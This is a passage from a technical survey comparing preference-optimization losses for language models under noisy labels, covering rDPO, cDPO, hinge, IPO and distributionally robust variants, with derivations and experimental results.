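DPO's gradient weight shrinks toward zero as the margin z grows, but rDPO's levels off above zero, so rDPO keeps increasing the margin at a steady rate. If small gradient steps could change one pair's margin freely, DPO would need about 550 times as many steps as rDPO to raise it from z = 5 to z = 10 at ε = 0.1.

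Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO also pushes the policy in the wrong direction harder than DPO does on flipped pairs. They argue that because flipped pairs are a minority, the net push is still in the right direction and stronger than DPO's.

### Why an unbiased loss can still overfit

That answer depends on the pushes from different pairs acting on shared parameters, where they can cancel. Unbiasedness applies to a fixed policy. If the policy is chosen before the labels flip, its rDPO loss, averaged over all possible flips, equals its clean loss. Training instead chooses the policy after the flips, using the recorded labels.

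In a model with few parameters and many comparisons, the difference hardly matters. Thousands of pairs affect each parameter, the flipped ones push against the others, and the correction balances the two groups. In a model that can set each margin separately, surviving and flipped labels can't offset each other, because each pair supplies only one of the two terms in the average. Either term alone drives the recorded margin upwards. In the setting that Fisch and colleagues analyse, every recorded margin can rise without limit, whether its label is right or wrong.

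If the share of labels that favour one answer reaches 1 − ε, q̂ reaches 1 and the best margin is infinite. In the example with a recorded share of 0.82, at least nine out of ten labels favour y⁺ for about 44% of pairs, so rDPO would have no finite target for those pairs. DPO would have none only when all ten labels agree, which happens for 14% of pairs.

Chowdhury and colleagues derive the variance of the unnormalized loss over random flips, which simplifies to ε(1 − ε)z². After division by 1 − 2ε, the standard deviation is 0.375 times the margin at ε = 0.1. For a clean margin of 5, rDPO's estimate of the clean loss averages to the correct value of 0.0067, but its standard deviation is about 1.9, so a single estimate is nearly useless.

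The theorem assumes that the margins are bounded. If they cannot exceed some value M, the loss cannot fall below a fixed level and its variance stays finite. The assumption also keeps the loss curved enough to locate the optimum. The error bound contains the factor 1/γ, where γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the permitted margins. For margins up to M, this factor is 2 + e^M + e^(−M), or about 9.5 for M = 2, 150 for M = 5 and 22,000 for M = 10. The guarantee therefore weakens rapidly at the large margins where overfitting to single pairs begins. The rDPO loss does not enforce this limit, so in practice it has to come from short training, overlap between comparisons or an explicit cap on the margin.

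The same problem was already known in classification, where this type of correction is called backward correction. *SIGUA* (2018) warns that with a flexible model such as a deep network, backward correction leads to negative losses and overfitting. To counter this, it reverses the gradient wherever the corrected loss turns negative. Wei and colleagues found it helpful to train with the ordinary loss first and switch to negative smoothing later, because networks tend to learn the clean examples before they memorize the wrong ones. In rDPO, a negative average training loss is a warning that either the policy has fitted the particular labels it was given or the assumed flip rate is too high, because the clean loss that rDPO estimates can never be negative.

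### Corrections with a bounded loss

The lack of a lower bound comes from this particular way of undoing flips. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, correct the model's predicted probability instead of its loss. Their loss for one pair is

−log[(e^z + a)/(e^z + 1)], where a = ε/(1 − ε).

This is the exact-likelihood loss discussed with cDPO, minus a constant. It also recovers 0.9 in the example with many labels, but it stays between 0 and log(1/a), which is 2.2 at ε = 0.1. A badly contradicted label has little influence under this loss, whereas rDPO gives such a label the most influence.

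Zhou and colleagues also use an unbiased loss, but with a squared error on probabilities instead of the logarithm. They code the two possible labels as +1 and −1, multiply them by 1/(1 − 2ε), and compare the result with the prediction 2σ(z) − 1. At ε = 0.1 the labels become ±1.25, which is outside the prediction's range of −1 to 1, just as q̂ can exceed 1 in rDPO. The squared error is still bounded because the prediction is bounded. They combine this loss with a different implicit reward and clipped margins, and prove an error of order n^(−1/2) for general policy classes. Their experiments are only a proof of concept.

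### The first experiments

Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO on two tasks in 2024. In the first, the language model GPT-2 Large received the first 20 tokens of an IMDb film review and had to continue it with positive sentiment. A separate sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The researchers generated four reviews per opening, formed all six pairs and kept those whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, which left 10,000 pairs for training. They flipped 40% of the labels and trained each method for 1,000 steps on batches of 16.

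| Method | Mean reward after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| DPO on clean labels | 0.99 |
| rDPO | 0.99 |
| SLiC (hinge loss) | 0.90 |
| DPO | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.83 |
| IPO (squared loss) | 0.82 |

rDPO had already reached 0.99 after 200 steps and stayed there, while DPO went from 0.93 to 0.72 and back to 0.88. The correction also helped RLHF. A reward model trained with it led to a mean reward of 0.94, against 0.87 with smoothing and 0.78 with the ordinary loss.

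The result shows that the correction can work under heavy noise, but the task is unusually favourable. DPO on clean labels scores 0.99 from step 200 onwards, so the reward is saturated and the test cannot show whether rDPO on noisy labels performs worse than training on clean data. The test also cannot reveal overoptimization, because a review of empty praise could satisfy the classifier. Almost every pair reflects the same preference for positive reviews, so right and wrong labels affect the same few features in opposite directions and cancel as the theorem requires. Training lasts 1,000 steps, or 1.6 passes through the data, which leaves the model little time to memorize individual pairs.

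The second task used Anthropic's helpful-harmless dialogues with their original labels, whose flip rate is unknown. The researchers tried ε from 0.1 to 0.4 for rDPO, found that 0.1 gave the best accuracy on test pairs, and used the same value for cDPO. Another language model then judged the generated answers against the dataset's chosen answers. The figures are percentage improvements in this win rate compared with the model before preference training.

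| Method | GPT-2 Large, judged by Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 7B, judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.20 | 45.78 |
| cDPO | 18.34 | 39.16 |
| rDPO | 24.32 | 51.20 |

The ranking is the same for both models. However, the researchers tuned ε only for rDPO and did not report how much results varied between training runs, so the two-point lead on the smaller model is weak evidence.

### Later replications

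Later papers use the name rDPO for different losses, so their results should be compared with care. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) writes the formula with a plus sign before the second term and without the division by 1 − 2ε, which makes it cDPO. *DARC* (2026) uses the name for a loss that assumes the worst label probability within a set. *PLC-DPO* found that its rDPO baseline performed close to DPO on three models and seven benchmarks without added noise, but it credits that baseline to a different paper (Park et al., 2024).

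Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) ran the cleanest replication in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. They flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated answers, and gave rDPO and cDPO the true flip rate. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for two passes with three random seeds. A reward model then compared its answers with those of a model trained with DPO on the unflipped labels, so a 50% win rate means it did as well as the model trained without the added flips.

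| Flip rate | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Share of DPO's loss that rDPO recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 49.4% | 85% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 36.6% | 46.6% | 59% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% | 35% |

As in the example with many labels, rDPO comes closest to the clean result, and cDPO is further from it than DPO. rDPO recovers less as the noise grows, which also fits the theory. By the 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule, 19,852 comparisons with 30% flips are only as informative as about 3,200 clean ones. Still, two methods that assess each comparison separately stayed above 53% at every flip rate, so a correction based on one global rate leaves much of the available information unused.

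Wang and colleagues tested more datasets and tuned every method. They trained models of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters on dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts, with 0%, 20% or 40% of labels flipped on top of the existing noise. GPT-5 compared the answers with those of the model before preference training. On average across these conditions, rDPO won 84.7% of comparisons on the larger model, against 71.4% for DPO and 70.7% for cDPO. On the smaller model, they won 74.5%, 65.9% and 63.6%. Wang and colleagues' own bounded loss did better than rDPO on both models, winning 85.9% on the larger and 79.4% on the smaller.

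Cancelling flips may explain only part of rDPO's lead over DPO. On the summaries, rDPO's gain over DPO with the larger model was 14 points with no added flips, 19 points with 20% added flips, and 21 points with 40%. With no added flips, the squared loss gained just as much, although it doesn't correct for flips. When Wang and colleagues applied the rDPO correction to reward models, it raised the average win rate by only 0.2 and 2 points.

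*ROPO* reports a contrary result on three datasets, where neither rDPO nor cDPO reliably reduced the damage that artificial noise did to DPO. It describes both as label smoothing, although they shift the loss in opposite directions.

Simulations by Luo and colleagues suggest that when rDPO works, it corrects the size of a model's weights but not their direction. The simulations used a linear model with known true weights and random flips. rDPO cut the relative error in the weights from 0.632 to 0.406, but the error in their direction stayed at 0.383. The flips had mainly shrunk the weights, and rDPO scaled them back up without improving the order in which the model ranked answers. When the flips depended on an irrelevant feature, they distorted the direction of the weights, and rDPO did not correct that either. On clean labels, rDPO raised the relative error from 0.162 to 0.445.

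For a language model, restoring the size of the margins still matters because it determines how far the policy moves from the reference. Lowering β would also move the policy further, but by the same factor on every pair. Random flips compress strong preferences most. At a flip rate of 10%, log-odds of 4.6 fall to 2.1, while log-odds of 0.41 fall only to 0.32. rDPO reverses this compression, provided that what the model learns from each comparison applies to enough others.

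## Losses with a target margin: hinge and squared error

rDPO gives the margin of a single comparison no stopping point, and the stopping point in cDPO depends on an assumed flip rate. Two other losses have a target margin built into their shape. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), falls in a straight line until the margin reaches 1 and is zero from there on. The squared loss, (z − 1/2)², has its minimum at a margin of one half and rises on both sides. Both limit how far one label can move a pair. Neither reduces the influence of a label that the model strongly contradicts, and the squared loss increases it.

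### The hinge loss and its original form

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, introduced the hinge loss to preference training. The name stands for sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback. Their loss for one comparison is

max(0, δ − log π(y⁺|x) + log π(y⁻|x)) − λ log π(y*|x).

The first part, the calibration term, applies the hinge to the model's own log-probabilities and contains no reference policy. With δ = 1, the value used in the paper, it reaches zero once the chosen answer is 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one. The second part, the regularizer, is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on a target answer y*, weighted by λ. It keeps the model close to its starting point, as the KL penalty does in RLHF, but doesn't require a second copy of the model in memory. The target can be a human-written answer or the best of several answers sampled from the model, and the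 choice made little difference.

Zhao and colleagues tested the loss on summaries of Reddit posts with a 770-million-parameter model. When they trained directly on human comparisons, the calibration loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer. They suspect that the compared summaries, which came from other models, were too unlike what their own model would write. The best checkpoint still beat human-written summaries 83% of the time according to a ranking model, up from 45% before training. When they trained on pairs that the model itself had generated and the ranking model had ordered, training was stable and the win rate reached 86%.

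Later papers mostly use a version from *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* by Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023). They replaced the raw log-probabilities with log ratios to the reference policy, which gives max(0, 1 − z), and dropped the regularizer because it did not significantly improve the results. They describe DPO as logistic regression on comparisons and the new hinge loss as the matching support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a boundary with a margin on either side.

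The change makes the target much larger. The new hinge reaches zero when the probability ratio has grown by a factor of e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 490 million at the β = 0.05 that Liu and colleagues used. The new hinge also measures from a different starting point. It requires a fixed improvement over the reference policy, whichever answer that policy made more likely, whereas the original trains the policy until the chosen answer is the more likely one.

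### The squared loss and its target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derive the squared loss by replacing DPO's reward, an unbounded log-odds, with the probability that an answer beats a random answer from the distribution that produced the data. This reward lies between 0 and 1, so the KL penalty always has an effect. They call the method identity preference optimization (IPO) because it uses the preference probability without transforming it.

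In the exact solution of the KL-penalized problem, the margin between two answers equals the difference between their rewards. Suppose there are only two answers, equally common in the data, and everyone prefers the first. The first answer's random opponent is itself half the time, which counts as an even match, and the other answer half the time, which it always beats. Its reward is therefore 3/4, the other answer's is 1/4, and the margin is 1/2. If the reference policy gives both answers equal probability, the trained policy produces the first with probability σ(1/(2β)), which is 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1.

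The same number comes out of the loss. Each recorded comparison counts twice, once as a win for y⁺ with a target of 1 and once as a loss for y⁻ with a target of 0. The average of the two squared errors is

½ [(z − 1)² + z²] = (z − ½)² + ¼.

Im and Li write the loss with a target of ½, as (z − ½)², but Tang and colleagues write (z − 1)², as do Rafailov and colleagues in their work on overoptimization. Since (2z − 1)² is four times (z − ½)², the two versions train the same policy if the one with a target of 1 uses twice the β.

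At β = 0.1, a margin of one half means that the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's has grown by a factor of e⁵ (about 148) from its value under the reference policy. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that this may not be enough to rank the two answers correctly. If the reference policy made the rejected answer more than 148 times as likely as the chosen one, a policy with zero loss still gives the rejected answer the higher probability. For answers of 100 tokens, an average advantage of about 5% per token produces a gap of this size. The hinge loss relative to the reference policy has the same weakness, with a threshold of about 22,000.

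Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues ran IPO on the three-answer test in which DPO always ended up producing the first answer, and IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was high. The margins are not all one half, because the three pairs share their answers. The best compromise is a margin of 1/3 between neighbouring answers and 2/3 between the first and last. The first answer then has probability 45% at β = 1 and 96% at β = 0.1.

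### What each loss learns from many labels

Suppose that a pair has very many labels and that a share q of them, more than half, favours y⁺. For margins between −1 and 1, the average hinge loss is

q(1 − z) + (1 − q)(1 + z) = 1 − (2q − 1) z,

which falls as z rises. Above z = 1 only the opposing labels contribute, and the average, (1 − q)(1 + z), rises again. The minimum is therefore at z = 1 for every q between one half and 1. If all the labels agree, every margin of 1 or more gives a loss of zero.

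Random flips at rate e turn a true preference p into a recorded share of q = e + (1 − 2e)p. For any e below one half, q stays on the same side of one half as p, so flips do not change the margin that minimizes the expected hinge loss. But that margin does not show how strong the preference is, since it is 1 for a preference of either 51% or 99%. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore class the hinge as a loss from which the preference probability cannot be recovered, unlike the logistic and squared losses, in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*.

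For the squared loss, the average is q(z − ½)² + (1 − q)(z + ½)². Its slope is 2z − (2q − 1), so the minimum is at

z = (2q − 1)/2 = (1 − 2e)(2p − 1)/2.

| True preference p | DPO, clean labels | DPO, 10% flips | Hinge, either case | Square, clean labels | Square, 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.39 |

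Under the squared loss, flipping a fraction e of the labels at random shrinks every margin by the same factor, 1 − 2e, whereas under DPO it shrinks the margins of strong preferences most. The resulting policy is the one that clean labels would give with β divided by 1 − 2e. Multiplying β by 1 − 2e therefore corrects for the flips exactly, if they are random and labels are plentiful. At a flip rate of 40%, the margins shrink to a fifth of their clean size. This may be why the squared loss did worst in the film-review test of Chowdhury and colleagues, which used that flip rate.

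The rDPO correction has a simple effect on the squared loss. Weighting the recorded and reversed labels as rDPO does gives

[(1 − ε)(z − ½)² − ε(z + ½)²] / (1 − 2ε) = (z − 1/(2(1 − 2ε)))² + constant.

For squared error, the correction moves the target margin from 0.5 to 0.625 at ε = 0.1. This target is still finite, whereas the corrected logistic loss has no finite target. The same correction harms the hinge loss, whose best margin the label flips had not moved. Beyond z = 1, the corrected hinge equals −ε(1 + z)/(1 − 2ε), which keeps falling as z grows, so the loss no longer has a margin at which to stop.

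The hinge is immune to flips only when the majority of the labels are right. If 60% of people prefer y⁺ and 30% of labels flip, the recorded share is 54%. With eleven labels on the pair, the majority is then wrong 39% of the time, compared with 25% without flips. With a single label, a flip always reverses the majority. If the model can fit each pair separately, a reversed label moves the margin to 1 in the wrong direction under the hinge and to one half under the squared loss. Flips also slow training with the hinge, because the slope of the average loss between −1 and 1 is proportional to 1 − 2e.

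### Gradient weights side by side

The gradient weight of the hinge loss is 1 below the target margin and 0 above it. The weight of the squared loss is 1 − 2z. It grows without limit as the model ranks the rejected response further above the chosen one, and it is negative when z exceeds ½.

| Loss | z = −5 | z = 0 | z = 1 | z = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.993 | 0.500 | 0.269 | 0.007 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 0.893 | 0.400 | 0.169 | −0.093 |
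| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | 1.118 | 0.625 | 0.394 | 0.132 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Square | 11 | 1 | −1 | −9 |

(The hinge has a corner at exactly z = 1, where the table uses the slope just above it.)

DPO, cDPO and rDPO all give a strongly contradicted label roughly twice its starting weight, and of the three only cDPO lowers the margin z at z = 5. The hinge loss gives a contradicted label the same weight as at the start, and its gradient is zero once the margin reaches the target. The squared loss gives a label at z = −5 eleven times its starting weight, and at z = 5 it lowers the margin more strongly than the other losses do.

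How strongly a loss restrains margins is therefore separate from how well it tolerates wrong labels. The squared loss restrains margins the most and tolerates wrong labels the least. The exact likelihood under random flips has the opposite combination, since it discounts contradicted labels but sets no finite target for the margin.

The weight of 11 overstates the danger in normal training, because the squared loss keeps margins small. If the model has learned to order a pair correctly with a margin of one half and then trains on that pair with the label reversed, z is −½ and the weight is 2, twice the starting weight. This is about the same increase as DPO's. Larger weights arise only when something else, such as a high learning rate, has pushed the margins far beyond their targets.

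However, the squared loss in IPO bounds only the margin that a mislabelled pair can reach, not its gradient weight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends IPO for data with an unknown noise rate on the grounds that mislabelled pairs have bounded influence. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) applies a stricter standard from robust statistics, under which a mislabelled pair's influence must approach zero as the pair becomes more extreme. Of the losses it compares, only the one it proposes meets that standard.

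### The family of convex losses

Tang and colleagues place DPO, the hinge and the squared loss in one family, generalized preference optimization (GPO). They treat preference learning as classification, where the model predicts which of two answers people prefer and z measures how strongly it predicts the recorded label. Any classification loss f gives a preference loss f(z), as long as f is decreasing at z = 0, so that training starts in the right direction. Three older classification losses had no counterpart in preference training: the exponential loss e^(−z), the truncated quadratic max(0, 1 − z)², and the Savage loss 1/(1 + e^z)².

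*Generalized Preference Optimization* focuses on how the losses behave when z is large. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses keep increasing z, but with ever smaller gradients. The hinge and truncated quadratic losses have zero gradient once z passes the target margin, and the squared loss pushes z back down towards it, so these three restrain the policy more at the same β. On the three-answer test, policies trained with the other losses tended to collapse onto a single answer, while policies trained with these three did not.

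A loss's tolerance of wrong labels depends on its slope where z is very negative, and convexity limits that tolerance. The slope of a convex function never decreases as z rises, so the gradient weight never increases. A label that the model contradicts must therefore weigh at least as much as it did at z = 0. The hinge gives such labels exactly this minimum weight, while the exponential loss gives a weight of 148 at z = −5. A loss that discounts contradicted labels has to be non-convex in z or use information other than the margin. The Savage loss is non-convex, although Tang and colleagues list it among the convex losses. Its weight is 0.25 at z = 0 and 0.013 at z = −5, which fits their remark that it has proved robust to outliers.

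The same β restrains the policy more under some losses than others. Near the reference policy, the ratio of a smooth loss's curvature to its slope at z = 0 determines how strongly it restrains the policy. This ratio is ½ for DPO and 2 for the squared loss with a target of one half, so DPO needs about four times the β for the same restraint.

Tang and colleagues tested the six losses on a summarization task over a wide range of β, using a preference model with 11 billion parameters to judge quality. The squared and truncated quadratic losses did best at a β of about 1, and the others mostly at about 10. With β tuned for each loss, all six reached a similar peak quality at a similar KL divergence. In a second test with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge, the choice of β again mattered more than the choice of loss. These experiments did not add label noise, so they compare only how the losses control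 the distance from the reference policy. On that evidence, a target margin offers little benefit beyond what tuning β and the length of training would provide.

A bounded reward keeps the KL penalty effective, but Rafailov and colleagues found that IPO reduced overoptimization without eliminating it. Some claims for IPO therefore look too strong. For example, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which uses IPO to train models against adversarial prompts, states that IPO's bounded preferences resolve DPO's overoptimization.

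### Experiments with noisy labels

Im and Li compared DPO, IPO and the hinge under controlled noise. They trained Llama 3.1 8B for two passes over sets of statements that either express or reject a behaviour, flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels, and averaged the results over ten runs. Accuracy on held-out statements followed similar curves for all three losses, but it varied with the distance between the model's internal representations of the two kinds of statement. Accuracy withstood higher flip rates on "willingness to make acausal trades", where the representations were far apart, than on "desire to remove safety precautions".

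Their theory of short training gives the same guarantee for every loss in the family. If the two kinds of example are well separated and numerous, the error stays near zero until the flip rate nears one half. If they are poorly separated, the number of comparisons needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2e)², the same factor as for rDPO. It makes sense that the choice of loss matters little when training is short, because at z = 0 each of these losses weights all pairs equally. The first steps therefore point in the same direction, and differences appear only after the margins have spread out.

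Nishimori and colleagues trained for much longer, with 100 passes over 10,000 pairs of handwritten digit images. A simulated labeller tended to prefer the larger digit, and they then flipped some of the labels. They trained a reward model instead of a language model and measured how often it picked the larger digit in new pairs.

| Flip rate | Logistic | Hinge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.8% | 89.4% |
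| 10% | 80.8% | 81.2% |
| 20% | 73.9% | 74.5% |
| 30% | 66.2% | 66.5% |
| 40% | 58.3% | 57.6% |

Accuracy fell as much with the hinge loss as with the logistic loss, even though random flips do not change the margin that minimizes the hinge loss when labels are plentiful. With one label per pair and 100 passes, the network could easily fit individual wrong labels, and a finite target margin does not prevent that. The ramp loss, a hinge that also levels off for strongly contradicted labels, still reached 70.8% accuracy at a flip rate of 40%.

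*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* gives the most favourable report on IPO, concluding that it tolerates noisy labels while DPO degrades without label smoothing. The noisy labels came from a probe trained on 500 labelled examples and then used to label up to 50,000 pairs. On the HH-RLHF conversations, IPO models trained on the probe's labels won or tied 55% to 94% of comparisons with IPO models trained on the original labels. The corresponding range for DPO was 33% to 39%. A small human evaluation on the same dataset also favoured IPO with the probe's labels.

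A second test in the same paper undercuts this conclusion. It compares models trained on the probe's labels with models trained on random labels, half of which are wrong. Across three datasets and five models, IPO with the probe's labels lost more comparisons than it won in 12 of 15 cases, whereas DPO did so in only 2. If random labels produce a better model than informative ones, the training has not made good use of the labels, so replacing accurate labels with noisy ones will do little harm. Some of the high scores are also mostly ties. The 94% for Gemma 3 4B includes 73% ties, and at least one of the two models in that comparison occasionally produced degenerate text.

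## Training against the worst case

DPO and the losses that modify it so far all minimize an average over the recorded comparisons. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) minimizes the worst average over many possible versions of the data. Its uncertainty set contains every distribution Q of comparisons within a distance ρ of the training distribution P, and training solves

min over policies of [ max over Q with D(Q, P) ≤ ρ of E_Q[ℓ(z)] ].

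The inner maximum is like an adversary who sees the current policy and picks the Q that gives it the highest average loss. If comparisons after deployment follow a distribution in the set, the policy's average loss on them is at most this worst-case value.

DRO methods for DPO differ in whether the adversary can change the prompts, the answers or the labels, and this determines how they treat a mislabelled pair.

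### Reweighting whole comparisons

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) lets the adversary change the whole distribution, because a model's users may have different preferences from the people who labelled its data. Its KLDPO method measures the distance between distributions by KL divergence, and its WDPO method uses Wasserstein distance.

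A KL adversary cannot invent comparisons, because the divergence is infinite for any distribution that contains a comparison absent from the data. It can only change the weights p_i of the n recorded comparisons, which start at 1/n. The worst weights maximize

Σ p_i ℓ_i − τ Σ p_i log(n p_i),

where ℓ_i is the DPO loss on pair i and τ is the multiplier that enforces the limit on the divergence. At the maximum, the derivative ℓ_i − τ log(n p_i) − τ is the same for every pair, so

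p_i ∝ e^(ℓ_i/τ).

Each step of KLDPO computes the losses, turns them into these weights, and follows the gradient of the weighted loss. A smaller τ corresponds to a larger uncertainty set. Xu and colleagues choose τ in advance rather than solving for the value that matches a given ρ.

Since ℓ(−z) − ℓ(z) = z, a pair at margin −z gets e^(z/τ) times the weight of a pair at z. For z = 2, the factor is 7.4 at τ = 1 and about 490 million at τ = 0.1. The experiments used values of τ as low as 0.005, where margins of −0.1 and 0.1 are enough to produce the same factor of 490 million. Taken literally, the formula at such a small τ puts nearly all the weight on the worst-fitted pair as soon as the margins begin to spread.

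Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the weights. Their algorithm finds the worst weights within each minibatch using a general-purpose solver, though the solution is simply to move a total weight of ρ from the pairs with the lowest losses to the pair with the highest. In a batch of 16 with ρ = 0.1, the worst pair's weight rises from 0.0625 to 0.1625. At ρ = 1, that pair has all the weight. The method is designed for shifts in the mix of prompts, but the weights apply to whole comparisons, including their labels.

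### What reweighting does to the margin

Substituting the worst-case weights into the KLDPO objective at fixed τ gives τ log[(1/n) Σ e^(ℓ_i/τ)]. Minimizing this is equivalent to minimizing the sum of σ(z)^(−1/τ) over the recorded labels. At τ = 1, each term in the sum is the exponential loss e^(−z) plus a constant.

Suppose that a pair has very many labels and a share q of them favours y⁺. Its part of the sum is proportional to

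q σ(z)^(−1/τ) + (1 − q) σ(−z)^(−1/τ),

which is lowest at

z = [τ/(1 + τ)] · log(q/(1 − q)).

This is DPO's best margin multiplied by a constant below 1. So if labels are plentiful and the policy can set every margin separately, KLDPO with τ = 0.1 learns the same policy as DPO with β eleven times as large. With one label per pair, q is 1 and the best margin is infinite, as under DPO.

Given this equivalence, when KLDPO beats DPO at the same β in the experiments, it may simply be because KLDPO stays closer to the reference policy.

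### Moving the data points

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions measures how far one has to move the data points of the first to obtain the second. A WDPO adversary can therefore alter the comparisons themselves. Moving a data point u by a small distance d raises its loss by at most d times the length of the gradient ∇ᵤℓ. Within a limit of ρ on the root mean square of these distances, the adversary does most damage by moving each point in proportion to its gradient, which gives the approximate objective

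average of ℓ + ρ · √(average of ‖∇ᵤℓ‖²).

Xu and colleagues use this gradient penalty in place of the exact worst case. The approximation error is of order 1/n if ρ shrinks as 1/√n. Because text is discrete, an implementation has to take the gradient in a continuous representation such as token embeddings. Each step also needs two gradient computations, so they trained the largest model in their experiments only with KLDPO.

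By the chain rule, ‖∇ᵤℓ‖ = σ(−z) ‖∇ᵤz‖. The penalty therefore discourages margins that change sharply when the text changes slightly, and it weights a pair most heavily when the model contradicts the label. Because σ(−z) shrinks as z grows, the penalty doesn't keep a single pair's margin finite unless the margin also becomes much more sensitive to wording as it grows.

*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the distance used to measure how far data is moved may not match people's sense of similarity. Two prompts with nearby embeddings can call for opposite answers, and a model that treats them alike is then robust to a change that should alter its answer.

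### The guarantees

For log-linear policies, Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the learned weights shrinks as n^(−1/4) for both KLDPO and WDPO, compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO.

The slower rate arises because the proof bounds the error in the weights indirectly, through the loss. For DPO, the gradient of the average loss can be written explicitly and its random error bounded. The inner maximum prevents this, so the proof first bounds the error in the loss, which is of order n^(−1/2). Near the optimum, the loss grows with the square of the distance from the optimal weights, so taking the square root gives a rate of n^(−1/4) for the weights. For KLDPO, the bound also grows exponentially with the largest possible loss on a pair.

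Sahu and Wells (2025), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, find a gap in this proof, which bounds the loss for a policy fixed in advance but then applies the bound to the policy that training selected from the same data. They repair the argument for their own method, which fits differences in reward by least squares, and prove the n^(−1/2) rate for it under Wasserstein and KL uncertainty. In their introduction they extend this rate to WDPO and KLDPO, but they later say only that the analysis should carry over if certain conditions hold for the DPO loss. The slow rate may therefore be due more to the proof technique than to the methods.

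Even at the fast rate, the learned weights converge to the best policy for the worst case at the chosen ρ, which generally differs from the policy that clean preferences imply. rDPO's theorem instead concerns the distance to the clean optimum. The theorems for KLDPO and WDPO also require every distribution in the uncertainty set to have good coverage, which is a stronger assumption than good coverage in the training data alone.

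For the total variation method, Mandal and colleagues bound the worst-case loss instead of the weights. Getting within δ of the best possible value takes about 1/δ² steps, each with a minibatch of about 1/δ² comparisons, for a total of about 1/δ⁴ comparisons. The batches must be large because the worst case within a small batch is a biased estimate of the worst case over the whole distribution.

### Tests under changed preferences

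Xu and colleagues tested a controlled shift in preferences with the small language model GPT-2. A classifier scored texts for anger and fear, and the training labels came from a reward that weighted anger at 0.1 and fear at 0.9. They scored the trained models with weights on anger from 0 to 1. DPO did best near the training mixture and deteriorated as the weight moved towards anger, while both robust methods, WDPO and KLDPO, stayed stable. When Sahu and Wells repeated the test on 64 held-out prompts, the two methods improved only modestly on DPO.

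In a second test, Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on labels from two of the reward model ArmoRM's 19 objectives, which include truthfulness and complexity. They evaluated the models on five objectives, three of which were not used in training. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five.

The third test used standard benchmarks. For each prompt in the HelpSteer2 dataset, the model generated ten answers, and the answers with the highest and lowest ArmoRM scores formed a pair. The table gives benchmark scores in percent for the two larger models.

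| Model and method | IFEval | BBH | MATH | GPQA | MUSR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, DPO | 55 | 45 | 8 | 24 | 36 | 30 |
| 3B, KLDPO, τ = 0.005 | 74 | 46 | 19 | 26 | 35 | 32 |
| 3B, WDPO, ρ = 0.005 | 62 | 45 | 6 | 25 | 36 | 30 |
| 8B, DPO | 62 | 50 | 3 | 29 | 44 | 33 |
| 8B, KLDPO, τ = 0.005 | 72 | 51 | 24 | 29 | 34 | 37 |
| 8B, KLDPO, τ = 0.01 | 75 | 51 | 22 | 31 | 36 | 37 |

KLDPO's large gains are on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and on MATH. On MUSR, which tests multistep reasoning about short stories, the 8B model scored 8 to 10 points lower with KLDPO than with DPO.

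The DPO baseline looks unusually weak. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) trained the same 8B model with ordinary DPO on pairs labelled by ArmoRM, and it scored 75.4% on IFEval, 19.5% on MATH and 38.0% on MUSR, close to KLDPO's scores. The two training set-ups differ, including in length, but the comparison suggests that KLDPO mainly avoided damage that a milder DPO run would also have avoided. A DPO run with a larger β would test this directly.

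Mandal and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback dataset. They tested it on held-out data from the same source and on two other datasets, HHH Alignment and MT-Bench.

| Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| Total variation, ρ = 0.2 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| Total variation, ρ = 0.4 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
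| Total variation, ρ = 0.8 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| Total variation, ρ = 1.0 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

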